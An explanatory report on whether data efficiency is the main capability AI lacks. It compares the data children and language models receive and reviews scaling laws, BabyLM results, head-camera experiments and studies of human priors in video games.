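# Data efficiency in deep learning: whether it is the main missing capability, and whether gigawatt data centres would supply it

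## What data efficiency is, and the argument about it

Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is the ability to reach a given level of performance from little data. By the age of three, a child has heard at most about 30 to 40 million words, while developers routinely train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on trillions. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) asks why the models need so much more to reach basic competence. Some researchers and commentators hold that data efficiency is the most important ability current AI lacks, and that its absence is a worse problem than any shortage of computing power. If they are right, even a training run that draws a gigawatt of electricity would not solve the main problem. Their opponents reply that the comparison with children is unfair or matters less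 than it seems.

### The basic terms

A language model reads text as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, and assigns probabilities to the token that could come next. It produces a whole answer one token at a time by repeating this step, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The model is a neural network with billions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

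Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. If that probability was one in eight, the loss is about 2.1; if it was one in two, the loss is about 0.7. Lower is better, but loss can't reach zero because nobody could predict every next word of a text.

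Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Engineers usually estimate it at six operations per parameter per token, so training a network of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same compute could train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more.

In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Developers then adjust the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Once the model is in service, its parameters stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its parameters. The model can still pick up a new task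 from examples or instructions in its prompt, which is called in-context learning.

### A curve rather than a number

A learner's data efficiency is a curve that gives its performance at each amount of data, rather than a single figure. To compare two learners, we choose a level of performance and find how much data each needs to reach it. If one needs 10 million tokens and the other 50 million, the first has a data multiplier of 5 at that level. The multiplier may well be different at another level.

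Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss, make this precise. In the simple form that Frank uses,

L = E + B / D^β

where L is the loss, D the amount of data, and E the part of the loss that no amount of data removes. B and β are constants fitted to measurements. The second term is the excess loss, the part that learning can still get rid of. Suppose β is 0.3. Halving the excess loss then takes about ten times as much data, and halving it again takes ten times as much once more.

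A method can improve on this in two ways. If it lowers B, it saves the same factor of data everywhere on the curve. If it raises β, the saving grows as performance improves. Suppose two hypothetical learners both have B equal to 1, but β is 0.3 for the first and 0.4 for the second. To reduce the excess loss to 0.01, the first needs about 4.6 million tokens and the second needs 100,000, a multiplier of 46. To reduce it to 0.001, the first needs 10 billion and the second about 32 million, a multiplier of over 300. So any single ratio between people and machines depends on the level of performance at which they are compared.

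Data efficiency also depends on how performance is measured. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) followed Pythia-160m, a small research model with 160 million parameters, through its training on about 300 billion tokens. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, fell from about 63,000 to about 50. Meanwhile, its score on a grammar test rose from near 50 percent, the level expected by chance, to 74 percent. The two curves would give different estimates of how much data the model needed. The make-up of the data matters too. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from recordings of more and more children. Prediction of new speech improved, but grammar scores showed no clear trend.

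Children's learning curves may not even have the same shape as those of models. Frank used checklists on which the parents of 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, had marked the words their child could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of speech counted equally, κ would be 1. The fitted values run from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, a child who is a tenth older has odds about 2.7 times as high, compared with 1.1 times if every hour counted equally. Frank then trained networks of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, and their κ values clustered around 1. This suggests that children learn more from each successive word and the networks do not. If so, no fixed multiplier could relate children's data efficiency to that of the networks. However, the checklists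 record only what children say, so some of the steep rise may come from growing control over speech. Frank himself warns that his evidence is a statistical fit, made without any intervention.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Data efficiency is the general relation between data and performance. Compute efficiency is how little arithmetic a learner needs to reach the same performance. Total data efficiency is how little data a system needs when it is trained starting from random parameters. Marginal data efficiency is how little further data an already trained system needs to learn one more skill.

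These can differ greatly. In an invented example, two systems with networks of the same size learn to recognise birds from recordings of their calls and reach the same accuracy.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings needed for the first 500 species | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Passes over each recording | 1 | 50 |
| Recordings processed in training | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Further recordings for one more species | 10 | 1,000 |

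Trained from scratch, System B has a data multiplier of 10, but it does five times as much arithmetic as System A and needs a hundred times as many recordings for each species added later. System B is the better choice for a fixed list of 500 birds and a small archive. If the list keeps growing, System B's lead in total data shrinks with each addition and disappears after about 900.

Language models have mostly followed System A's path. Because text was plentiful and computing power was scarce, developers had good reason to use fresh text instead of trying to extract more from each page. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, needed over a thousand times as much training text as a person can read in a lifetime, so its total data efficiency was very poor. Once trained, though, it could do many new text tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt, so its marginal data efficiency on those tasks looked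 close to a person's.

In reinforcement learning, how data-efficient a model looks depends on what counts as data. A student tries a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. If every attempt counts, the model looks far less efficient than the student. But the model generates the attempts itself, and only the task and the scores come from outside. If only tasks count, the same training looks much more data-efficient, though it still takes a lot of computation.

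### The argument in four premises

People have complained since the 2010s, before chatbots, that neural networks need too much data. Image classifiers needed hundreds or thousands of labelled photographs to learn a kind of object, and game-playing systems needed more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar could not learn the game by reinforcement learning from scratch. It first had to imitate 971,000 games between people, or about 18 years of continuous play, before it practised against itself.

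The complaint's current form comes mainly from Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years. He thinks AI has improved mainly because developers train it on more and better data. This report reconstructs the argument as the four premises below, chosen so that each is one somebody in the debate could reject. Neither Patel nor anyone else sets the argument out this way.

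1. People become competent from far less data than present neural networks need.
2. Prior knowledge, whether inherited or learned earlier in life, does not explain the difference away.
3. More computation with present methods reduces the difference only by a small factor.
4. The difference limits what AI can do.

The conclusion is that AI mainly needs new learning methods, and that scale will not do instead.

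Hardly anyone disputes the first premise as a claim about total amounts of data. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) reports Frank's comparison: toddlers start to produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but if you train GPT-2 on 30 million, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". Because this holds the number of words equal, it is more informative than comparing a child with a commercial model that can do far more than a child. But it doesn't explain why the model does worse. *Baby Scale* (2026) names the models' architecture, how they are trained and the kind of data they are trained on as likely contributors, and only some of these are faults in the learning method.

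The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A child starts with whatever evolution built in, and a learner driver has already spent sixteen years seeing and moving about. Patel answers that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold anything like the parameters of a leading model, which take up terabytes. His other reply is about marginal data efficiency and does not depend on biology. He writes that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, whereas AI systems do even after pretraining. This reply is better because pretraining was supposed to supply the missing background. However, it needs evidence about trained models, and GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples in a prompt already shows that data efficiency depends on the kind of skill and on how the model learns it.

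Patel bases the third premise on scaling laws, which put an upper limit on how much data a bigger model can save. But the premise as stated also covers other ways of using computation. Developers can train a model repeatedly on the same text, generate new text from old, or have the model practise inside a world model, which is a learned simulator of an environment. Any one of these could make the premise false, even if Patel's calculation is entirely correct about bigger models.

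Patel, the best-known advocate of the argument, accepts its fourth and last premise only for some jobs. A company that trains a model wastefully can spread the cost over billions of sessions, so collecting the data may be worth it for common office tasks. He worries about work that keeps presenting problems nobody could have rehearsed, and he counts software engineering as work of that kind. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote.

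Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that new learning methods are the *main* need, because none of them compares data efficiency with other defects. Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six unsolved problems, along with hierarchical planning, continual learning (learning that continues after release), learning from video, generalization and reliability. A system could learn from very few examples and still forget them all by the next day. But the defects may share a cause. Albert Gu, in *More learning, less data*, suggests that most of the work in training large models now goes into preparing data because the models learn inefficiently, so people have to sift the data first. If he is right, better learning methods would ease several problems at once, and it would be easier to argue that they are the main need.

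### Who holds what

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Bouchard that something fundamental is missing. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Part of his evidence is that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project beforehand. Byrnes guesses that a system with this core could learn from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip. That guess rests mostly on his views about what the brain computes, and less on the data comparison. He puts general AI at "probably 5–25 years" away, and he expects that once the new kind of system does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of work.

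Starting from much the same diagnosis, Bouchard concludes that general AI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that nobody can say whether it is 30 years off or 120. Byrnes thinks an undiscovered method could turn up suddenly and run on little compute, whereas Bouchard thinks progress depends on basic science that has no timetable. Bouchard also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. That claim is too strong for data efficiency, because these models can learn from a few examples in a prompt.

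Samuel Knoche takes the other side in "Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap" (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that mainly disputes the second premise. He argues that people who learn to drive in thirty hours have already spent about two decades on something like pretraining. He grants that some algorithmic ideas are still missing but doubts that they will look exotic. He also disagrees with Byrnes about computation, expecting human-like learning to need more of it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, would be glad to see data efficiency solved but objects to making it the priority. He compares the preoccupation with it to spending a career fixing one's weaknesses instead of building on one's strengths. He argues that the brain shows efficient learning is possible, but not that it is the best route to useful AI.

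Investors have nevertheless funded work based on this conclusion. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* (2026) reports that Flapping Airplanes, a company that wants models to learn more as people do, raised $180 million. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion to build models that need a hundredth of the data current models use. Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are at least 100,000 times as data-efficient as current models. By that estimate, people would still be at least 1,000 times as data-efficient as a model that met Core Automation's target.

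## How much data people and models use

Flapping Airplanes' factor of 100,000 is easy to reproduce for language. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 105,000 hours by age 18 and has taken in about 210 million words. Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens. (At three quarters of a word per token it should be 280 million, but the difference hardly matters here.) He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 20 trillion, a model gets 100,000 times as much language as a person, and at 200 trillion it gets a million times as much.

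The number for people is the more certain of the two. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate that American children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence, which is somewhat below Patel's rate. The number for models is partly guesswork, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how much data they use. The figures that companies publish fall near the low end. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, which gives ratios of 75,000 and 180,000.

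*Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Patel's rate of intake, a person would take in about 1.1 trillion words in that time, so the estimate fits models from several years ago. Taking in Llama 3's training text at the same rate would take nearly a million years.

These ratios compare only how much language goes in, not how much is learned from it. Llama 3's training text covers dozens of languages, and 17 percent of it is computer code. The model can answer questions about tax law and pharmacology that no 18-year-old could. A person learning all of that would have to read much more than 200 million tokens, though surely far fewer than 15 trillion. Learning conditions also differ, some in the model's favour and some in the child's. Wilcox and colleagues point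 out that a model gets text already divided into words, whereas a child has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound. But a child can ask questions, which a model cannot do during pretraining.

### Driving and StarCraft II

Patel makes the same comparison for driving. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla owners have covered about 10 billion miles using Tesla's supervised self-driving software. Waymo's total is about 330,000 times the teenager's distance, and Tesla's is about 17 million times.

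They leave out the teenager's first 16 years. Patel allows for these and still thinks the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have driven for 6.7 million hours, about 70 times as long, and Tesla's for 330 million hours, about 3,600 times as long. So Patel's claim holds for Tesla but not for Waymo, unless we add the billions of miles Waymo's software has driven in simulation.

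Mileage is a poor measure of training data because most of a fleet's miles are uneventful and engineers choose which recordings to train on. The standard of driving also differs. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is a beginner, and beginners crash a lot, while Waymo's software has to handle events that most drivers never meet, with nobody at the wheel. If something happens once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive several million miles to record a few examples of it. The software must also fit on the small computer in the car. Some of the extra data is therefore needed to make the software reliable, and some to make up for a small network. Nobody has worked out how much is due to the learning method.

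The StarCraft II figures date from 2019 and are best treated as historical. After AlphaStar had imitated 18 years of human games, DeepMind ran 12 learners for 44 days, playing them against one another and earlier versions of themselves. Each learner processed roughly 25,000 new steps a second, and each step covered a little over a third of a second of game time. That comes to about 1,100 years of play per learner, or 13,300 years in total.

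Suppose a top human player has practised for 10,000 hours, which is 1.14 years of continuous play. AlphaStar imitated about 16 times that amount of play, and its self-play came to nearly 12,000 times that amount. Which figure to use depends on whether a system's own attempts count as data, the question raised in the previous section. The figure of 16 is relevant to the complaint that data is scarce, while 12,000 is relevant to the complaint that AlphaStar learned little from each game.

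### What children see, hear and touch

Critics object that the language ratio counts only words, which are a small part of the data a child receives. Patel accepts that including sensory input would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. On his figures, this lowers the ratio of model to human data from 100,000–1,000,000 to roughly 100–10,000.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks instead that young children take in more data than language models. In slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, he multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years, which gives about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, is 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has seen over 50 times as much data as a language model, and a 12-year-old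 about 170 times as much.

LeCun's rate per fibre is too high. In 2006, Koch and colleagues showed natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and measured the information sent by the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Their results, extended to people, give about 10 *bits* a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. Knoche redid the calculation with that rate, allowing for the overlap between the two eyes' views and using a 2026-sized training set.

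| | LeCun | Knoche |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 1.2 million (1 million per eye, less overlap) |
| Bits per fibre per second | 80 | 10 |
| Visual intake by age 12, in bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Bits per token | 16 | 4 |
| Information in the text, in bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Visual intake divided by text | about 170 | 15 |

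Knoche switches from 16 bits per token to 4 because 16 bits is the space a token takes up on a disk, not the information it carries. Text is predictable, so he assumes that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives about four bits for a token of four characters. If he had kept 16 bits, the last ratio would be about 4.

Even 15 probably overstates how much data the child gets. Knoche removed the predictable part of the text but could not do the same for the retina's output, beyond the compression that the retina itself does. A child who sees the same kitchen every morning has little left to learn from it by the thousandth morning, although most of what the optic nerve carries still counts as information in the engineering sense.

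At 4 bits per token, Knoche's 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits equal 600 trillion tokens. Patel's figure for all the senses together is 3,000 to 30,000 times smaller, even though it runs to adulthood rather than to age 12. The gap comes mostly from a disagreement about how much of the visual stream to count, and no measurement settles it. Many leading models train on images and video as well as text, so if we count what the child sees, we should count those too.

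So the sensory objection could account for the whole ratio or leave a factor of 10,000 unexplained, depending on a number that nobody knows. A different kind of evidence would therefore be useful.

### People born blind or deaf-blind

Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf may lack skills that depend on the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If the billions of visual tokens made people intelligent, people born blind would be much less intelligent.

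This is a good argument against LeCun's version of the objection, which counts only data from the optic nerve. A person blind from birth gets none of that data, so learning quickly can't require 10¹⁵ bits of vision.

The argument does not show that people learn from words alone. A blind child also hears, touches, moves about and handles things, and notices what happens as a result. How much data this supplies depends on vision's share of the total, which estimates put anywhere from about half to more than 99 percent. If the share is 99 percent, which favours Patel's argument more than a lower figure would, the other senses still supply 1 percent of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 2.4 × 10¹³ bits. Patel's 200 million tokens of language contain about 8 × 10⁸ bits. A blind child would therefore take in about 30,000 times as much raw information through the other senses as through words, so 200 million tokens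 is not a full count of a blind person's data.

People born both blind and deaf would be a stronger test, since only touch, smell, taste and movement remain, but there is little evidence. Such people are rare, and the most famous deaf-blind person, Helen Keller, could see and hear until the age of 19 months and later had a private teacher for years. Her case shows that a person can get a first-rate education through a channel as narrow as touch, but not how little data would have been enough from birth or without the teacher.

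Patel adds, less convincingly, that deaf people who use sign language and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. Patel gives no count, and a deaf child whose parents sign may get hours of signed language every day. Deaf children who get no accessible language in their early years often have lasting difficulties with language, which suggests that the amount and timing of input matter.

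Sight could still explain part of how sighted children learn words so quickly, even if blind children can learn them by other means. The argument from blindness therefore limits how much of human learning raw sensory bandwidth can explain, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the senses.

### The choice of yardstick

These comparisons count only the data used, but a data multiplier must compare the amounts needed to reach the same performance. Language models' performance is usually measured by loss. A reader commenting on Patel's essay at Dwarkesh objects that loss is an unfair measure of people, who would be far worse than a language model at predicting the next token.

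Language models were already better than people at predicting the next word by 2022. People don't practise this skill. A listener needs to understand a sentence and perhaps answer it, but nobody checks what probability the listener gave to each possible next word. If we compare people and models at equal loss, people show no advantage in data efficiency, because a person never catches up with a current model, however much they read.

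I don't think anybody believes this settles the matter, and it doesn't affect the first premise, which is about competence rather than loss. But it does weaken Patel's claim that people are thousands to millions of times as data-efficient as models. He gets those numbers by dividing the amount of data models use by the amount people use, and then treats the result as though both had reached the same level of performance.

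The reader then suggests a fairer measure, the ability to learn a language from material in the prompt, on which models seem to need less data than people. This comparison is also mismatched, because a model that can do this has already read trillions of tokens, so the test measures marginal data efficiency. A better test of total data efficiency would be to train a model on about as much language as a child gets and then set it tasks that people do well.

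### Models trained on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, about what a child has encountered by the age of 13, or on 10 million in a smaller track. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, entrants may otherwise use any model and data processing they like.

GPT-BERT, described in *GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024), won both text tracks in 2024. It learns both to predict the next token, as GPT models do, and to fill in tokens hidden during training using the words on both sides, as BERT models do. It predicts each hidden token from the position just before it, as in next-token prediction, so a single network can do both tasks with the same parameters. The final version was trained with one part next-token prediction to fifteen parts filling in hidden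 tokens.

Their main tests are BLiMP, EWoK and GLUE. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as a verb ending, and the model should give the higher probability to the grammatical one. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world, such as how objects move and where they are relative to one another. Guessing would score 50 on BLiMP and EWoK. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the researchers train the model a little further on these tasks before testing it. The baseline is an ordinary next-token model that the organisers supplied.

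| | Baseline, 100 million words | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 73.1 | 81.2 | 86.1 |
| GLUE | 69.0 | 76.5 | 81.5 |
| EWoK | 52.1 | 54.6 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT beat the baseline on all three tests with a tenth of the words. On its own, this result suggests a data multiplier of more than 10, but Charpentier and Samuel warn that the baselines had a smaller training budget, which may explain most of the difference.

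With a human amount of text, a model can come close to people on grammar, but it learns much less about the world. Wilcox and colleagues report that the best models of the first BabyLM round were only a few percentage points short of people on tests of grammar. Trained on the same amount of text, GPT-BERT scores only 8 points above guessing on EWoK, a set of questions about everyday things that a child could answer. A sample of its writing is also grammatical but factually wrong: "One of the most famous indigenous groups in Brazil is the Brazilian people."

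The grammar result needs a qualification, because the model trained on the same text repeatedly. Charpentier and Samuel trained the larger model for 15,625 steps on an average of 2 million tokens each, which is 31 billion tokens. The corpus holds roughly 130 million, so the model went over it more than 200 times. The corpus contains as much language as a 13-year-old has heard, but with repetition the model processed a couple of hundred times that amount. This is still far below a ratio of 100,000.

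The training text was not quite child-like either. A third came from the BabyLM collection, a third from educational web pages, and a third from Cosmopedia, which was written by a larger language model. That model had been trained on far more than 100 million words, and some of what it learned could have passed to the smaller model through Cosmopedia. When Charpentier and Samuel trained the 10-million-word model on the BabyLM collection alone, its BLiMP score fell by just 0.2 points and its EWoK score by 2, so its grammar, at least, didn't depend on the other two sources.

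Curriculum learning, which starts a model on short, simple sentences and moves on to harder ones, much as we teach children, has helped much less than one might expect. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) lists a first-round entrant that reordered sentences by difficulty. According to The Transmitter, curricula did not seem to produce better models, with one exception. In 2024 Suchir Salhan and collaborators kept the order of the text but changed which words they hid, starting with nouns and verbs and adding other parts of speech later. This improved performance in several languages. The failure of the simpler curricula counts against the idea that children learn quickly because adults give them easy material first, though a curriculum of written sentences is a poor imitation of what parents do.

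*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that average scores across the entries rose strongly with the amount of training compute. Some of the apparent gains in data efficiency came from more computation on the same data rather than better learning methods. In response, the organisers limited training compute as well as words in the next round. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that new training objectives and architectures tended to do best in that round.

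The 2025 round also added a track for models that learn by interacting with a teacher, which can adapt the material to the model (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). This is realistic in that children also interact with the people they learn from. But the teacher in this track may itself be a large language model, in which case the model being taught benefits indirectly from the trillions of tokens its teacher was trained on. A good score would then be weaker evidence of learning from little data than it appears.

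The organisers chose going beyond English as the theme for 2026, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces a multilingual track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. This was overdue, because the earlier findings about grammar came from English, which uses word endings relatively little. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report from one entrant, gives the rules for the two English tracks. They limit both the size of the corpus and the total amount of text a model sees in training, so 200 passes over the text would all count towards the limit. Entrants are still building on the 2024 winner. For example, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), an entry in the 10-million-word track, uses fewer parameters but more computation.

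### Models trained on infants' head-camera footage

BabyLM models train mostly on text, so their poor knowledge of the world may come from a lack of visual input. A second line of research trains models on video recorded from a child's point of view. Its best-known result comes from a 2024 experiment with footage from a camera that a boy named Sam wore occasionally between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Researchers at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech, Scientific American reported. That is about 1 percent of Sam's waking hours over the period.

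Training made the model's internal representation of a video frame more similar to that of the words spoken at the time, and less similar to that of words spoken at other times. When the researchers then gave it a noun and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. Brenden Lake, one of the researchers, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* that models can generalize from less input than they now get. The experiment supports this for a few dozen common nouns, but nouns for things in plain view are the easiest part of a language, and the main test pictures came from Sam's own footage.

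A larger and harder test gave a much worse result. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from young children's head cameras, with 673 hours of speech. CLIP+ learns by matching pictures with words, much like the model trained on Sam's footage, while LLaVA learns to write captions. The test had over 3,700 questions and used only words from each model's own training text. It covered nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, and guessing would score 50.

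CLIP+ scored 53.6 and LLaVA 50.5, so the models learned almost nothing about what the words refer to. Off-the-shelf models trained on enormous web datasets scored between 78.8 and 93.4 on the same kind of test.

The low scores could be due to the amount of footage, 863 hours, or to how poorly its words match its pictures. Lin and colleagues tested the second explanation by training the same two designs on a similar quantity of captioned photographs, and the scores rose to 66.5 and 61.9. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent who says "shall we go and see Grandma?" is usually looking at something else, such as a coat. They measured the match by comparing the similarity of real picture-and-word pairs with that of shuffled pairs, on a scale where 0 means no detectable difference. The captioned photographs scored 0.916 and the infants' footage 0.012.

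Lin and colleagues then deliberately attached some captions to the wrong photographs. CLIP+ scored 65.9 with a quarter of the captions mismatched, 64.6 with half and 61.2 with three quarters. Its score fell to the level of guessing only when every caption was wrong. I find the 61.2 result most informative, because CLIP+ still learned more from captions that were three-quarters wrong than from footage of real children's lives. Children do learn from those lives, so they must be getting something from them that these models miss. Lin and colleagues suggest that children may follow a speaker's gaze and pointing, or connect words with things that happened a little earlier or later.

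Still, the experiment doesn't compare models and children on equal terms. For a child who is awake 12 hours a day, 863 hours is about ten weeks, and ten-week-olds don't understand nouns either. Infants begin to recognise a few common words at around six months, after perhaps twice as much experience, all of it from a single life and with the chance to reach for things. The experiment does show that current designs depend heavily on tidy data. How they would do with three full years of untidy data is unknown, because nobody has released a collection that large.

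In Lin and colleagues' tests, adding the infants' video did not improve models' command of language, as it should have if the sensory objection is right and children learn language quickly because they see the world. A BERT model trained only on transcripts of the footage scored 72.4 on language tests, and 71.4 after further training with the video. The corresponding GPT-2 model dropped from 58.8 to 54.6. BabyLM's organisers added a track with images in 2024, and no entry beat the baselines they had supplied.

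## How much of the difference is prior knowledge

The models in the BabyLM and head-camera experiments started from random parameters, whereas children start with some prior knowledge. The argument's second premise is that this head start doesn't explain why people need so much less data. Testing that premise requires working out how much data prior knowledge can save and where people get that knowledge.

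### Why good expectations save data

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to revise beliefs given new evidence. Suppose a player is trying to work out the rule of an unfamiliar game. Before playing, the player gives every possible rule a probability, called its prior. For simplicity, suppose each event on the screen has a probability of 1 under the right rule and 1/2 under any wrong one. Each event the player sees then doubles the odds on the right rule.

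A newcomer who considers a million rules equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 999,999 on the right one. An experienced player, who has noticed a key and a door, gives the right rule one chance in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. Both players learn in the same way from the same events, each of which doubles the odds on the right rule. After ten events the experienced player's odds are 1,024 to 9, which is 99 percent certainty. The newcomer is still at 0.1 percent and needs 27 events to become as sure.

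The experienced player's prior was 100,000 times as good, but the data multiplier is only 2.7, because repeated doubling quickly makes up the difference. The multiplier is large only if the newcomer starts with far more possible rules. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, the newcomer would need about 10,000 events, and the multiplier would be about 1,000. A network with random parameters is in roughly this position, since even a million parameters can represent an enormous number of different rules.

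Expectations can also be wrong. A player who gives the right rule a probability of one in a billion billion needs 67 events, and a player who has ruled it out completely will never learn it.

People get their expectations from evolution and from earlier life. A teenager's years before the first driving lesson also count as data, so earlier life can explain people's marginal data efficiency but not their total data efficiency. Only evolution can supply knowledge without adding to the data a person has received since birth.

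Evolution certainly supplies some prior knowledge. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. Zador, a neuroscientist, argues that most animal behaviour is inborn in this way and owes little to clever learning. People are the hardest case for this view, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Even in people, though, inborn knowledge and learning work together. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn whose faces they are.

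### A game with its meaning removed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a simple game in which a figure runs along platforms, climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. Players were not told the goal. They also made versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route, and recruited 120 new people online for each. In another version, the ladders looked normal but needed an unusual sequence of key presses.

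| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need unusual key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects with misleading looks, such as spikes shown as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
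| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the main visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what a key is for saved people time. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when objects were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Two more general expectations mattered more: that anything that stands out is worth visiting, and that things that look alike behave alike. With all the cues masked, people moved about almost at random, and many reported that they could finish only by memorising the game.

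Dubey and colleagues also tested a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a built-in reward for curiosity. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the programs of the time, and the network needed about 4 million actions. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to it, which suggests that the altered games were not simply harder to see. The network did need nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attributed this to its convolutional design, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the picture and so builds in an assumption of similarity, meaning that even this network started with some prior knowledge.

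People still learned much faster than the program when they could use less of their prior knowledge. In the smaller game, they needed about 3,000 actions with the original textures and 6,500 with new ones that removed the objects' meanings and the clues about which surfaces they could use. The program needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people in the first case and about 600 times as many in the second. In the full game, masking everything made people 11 times slower. If it did the same in the smaller game, they would need about 33,000 actions, which is still less than a hundredth of the program's total.

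Some of the remaining difference is still prior knowledge. The fully masked game kept normal gravity and arrow-key controls, and people still knew that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. They report no measurements for this version, so nobody knows how slow people could become. Part of the remaining difference also comes from the program's age, as newer designs that plan inside a world model need much less practice.

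However, the slowdown when visual cues are removed may exaggerate what prior knowledge is worth. Adults can't switch off their expectations, so they may lose time looking for objects that are not there. Misleading cues slowed people more than missing cues did. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess and ended the game, while a program moving at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much.

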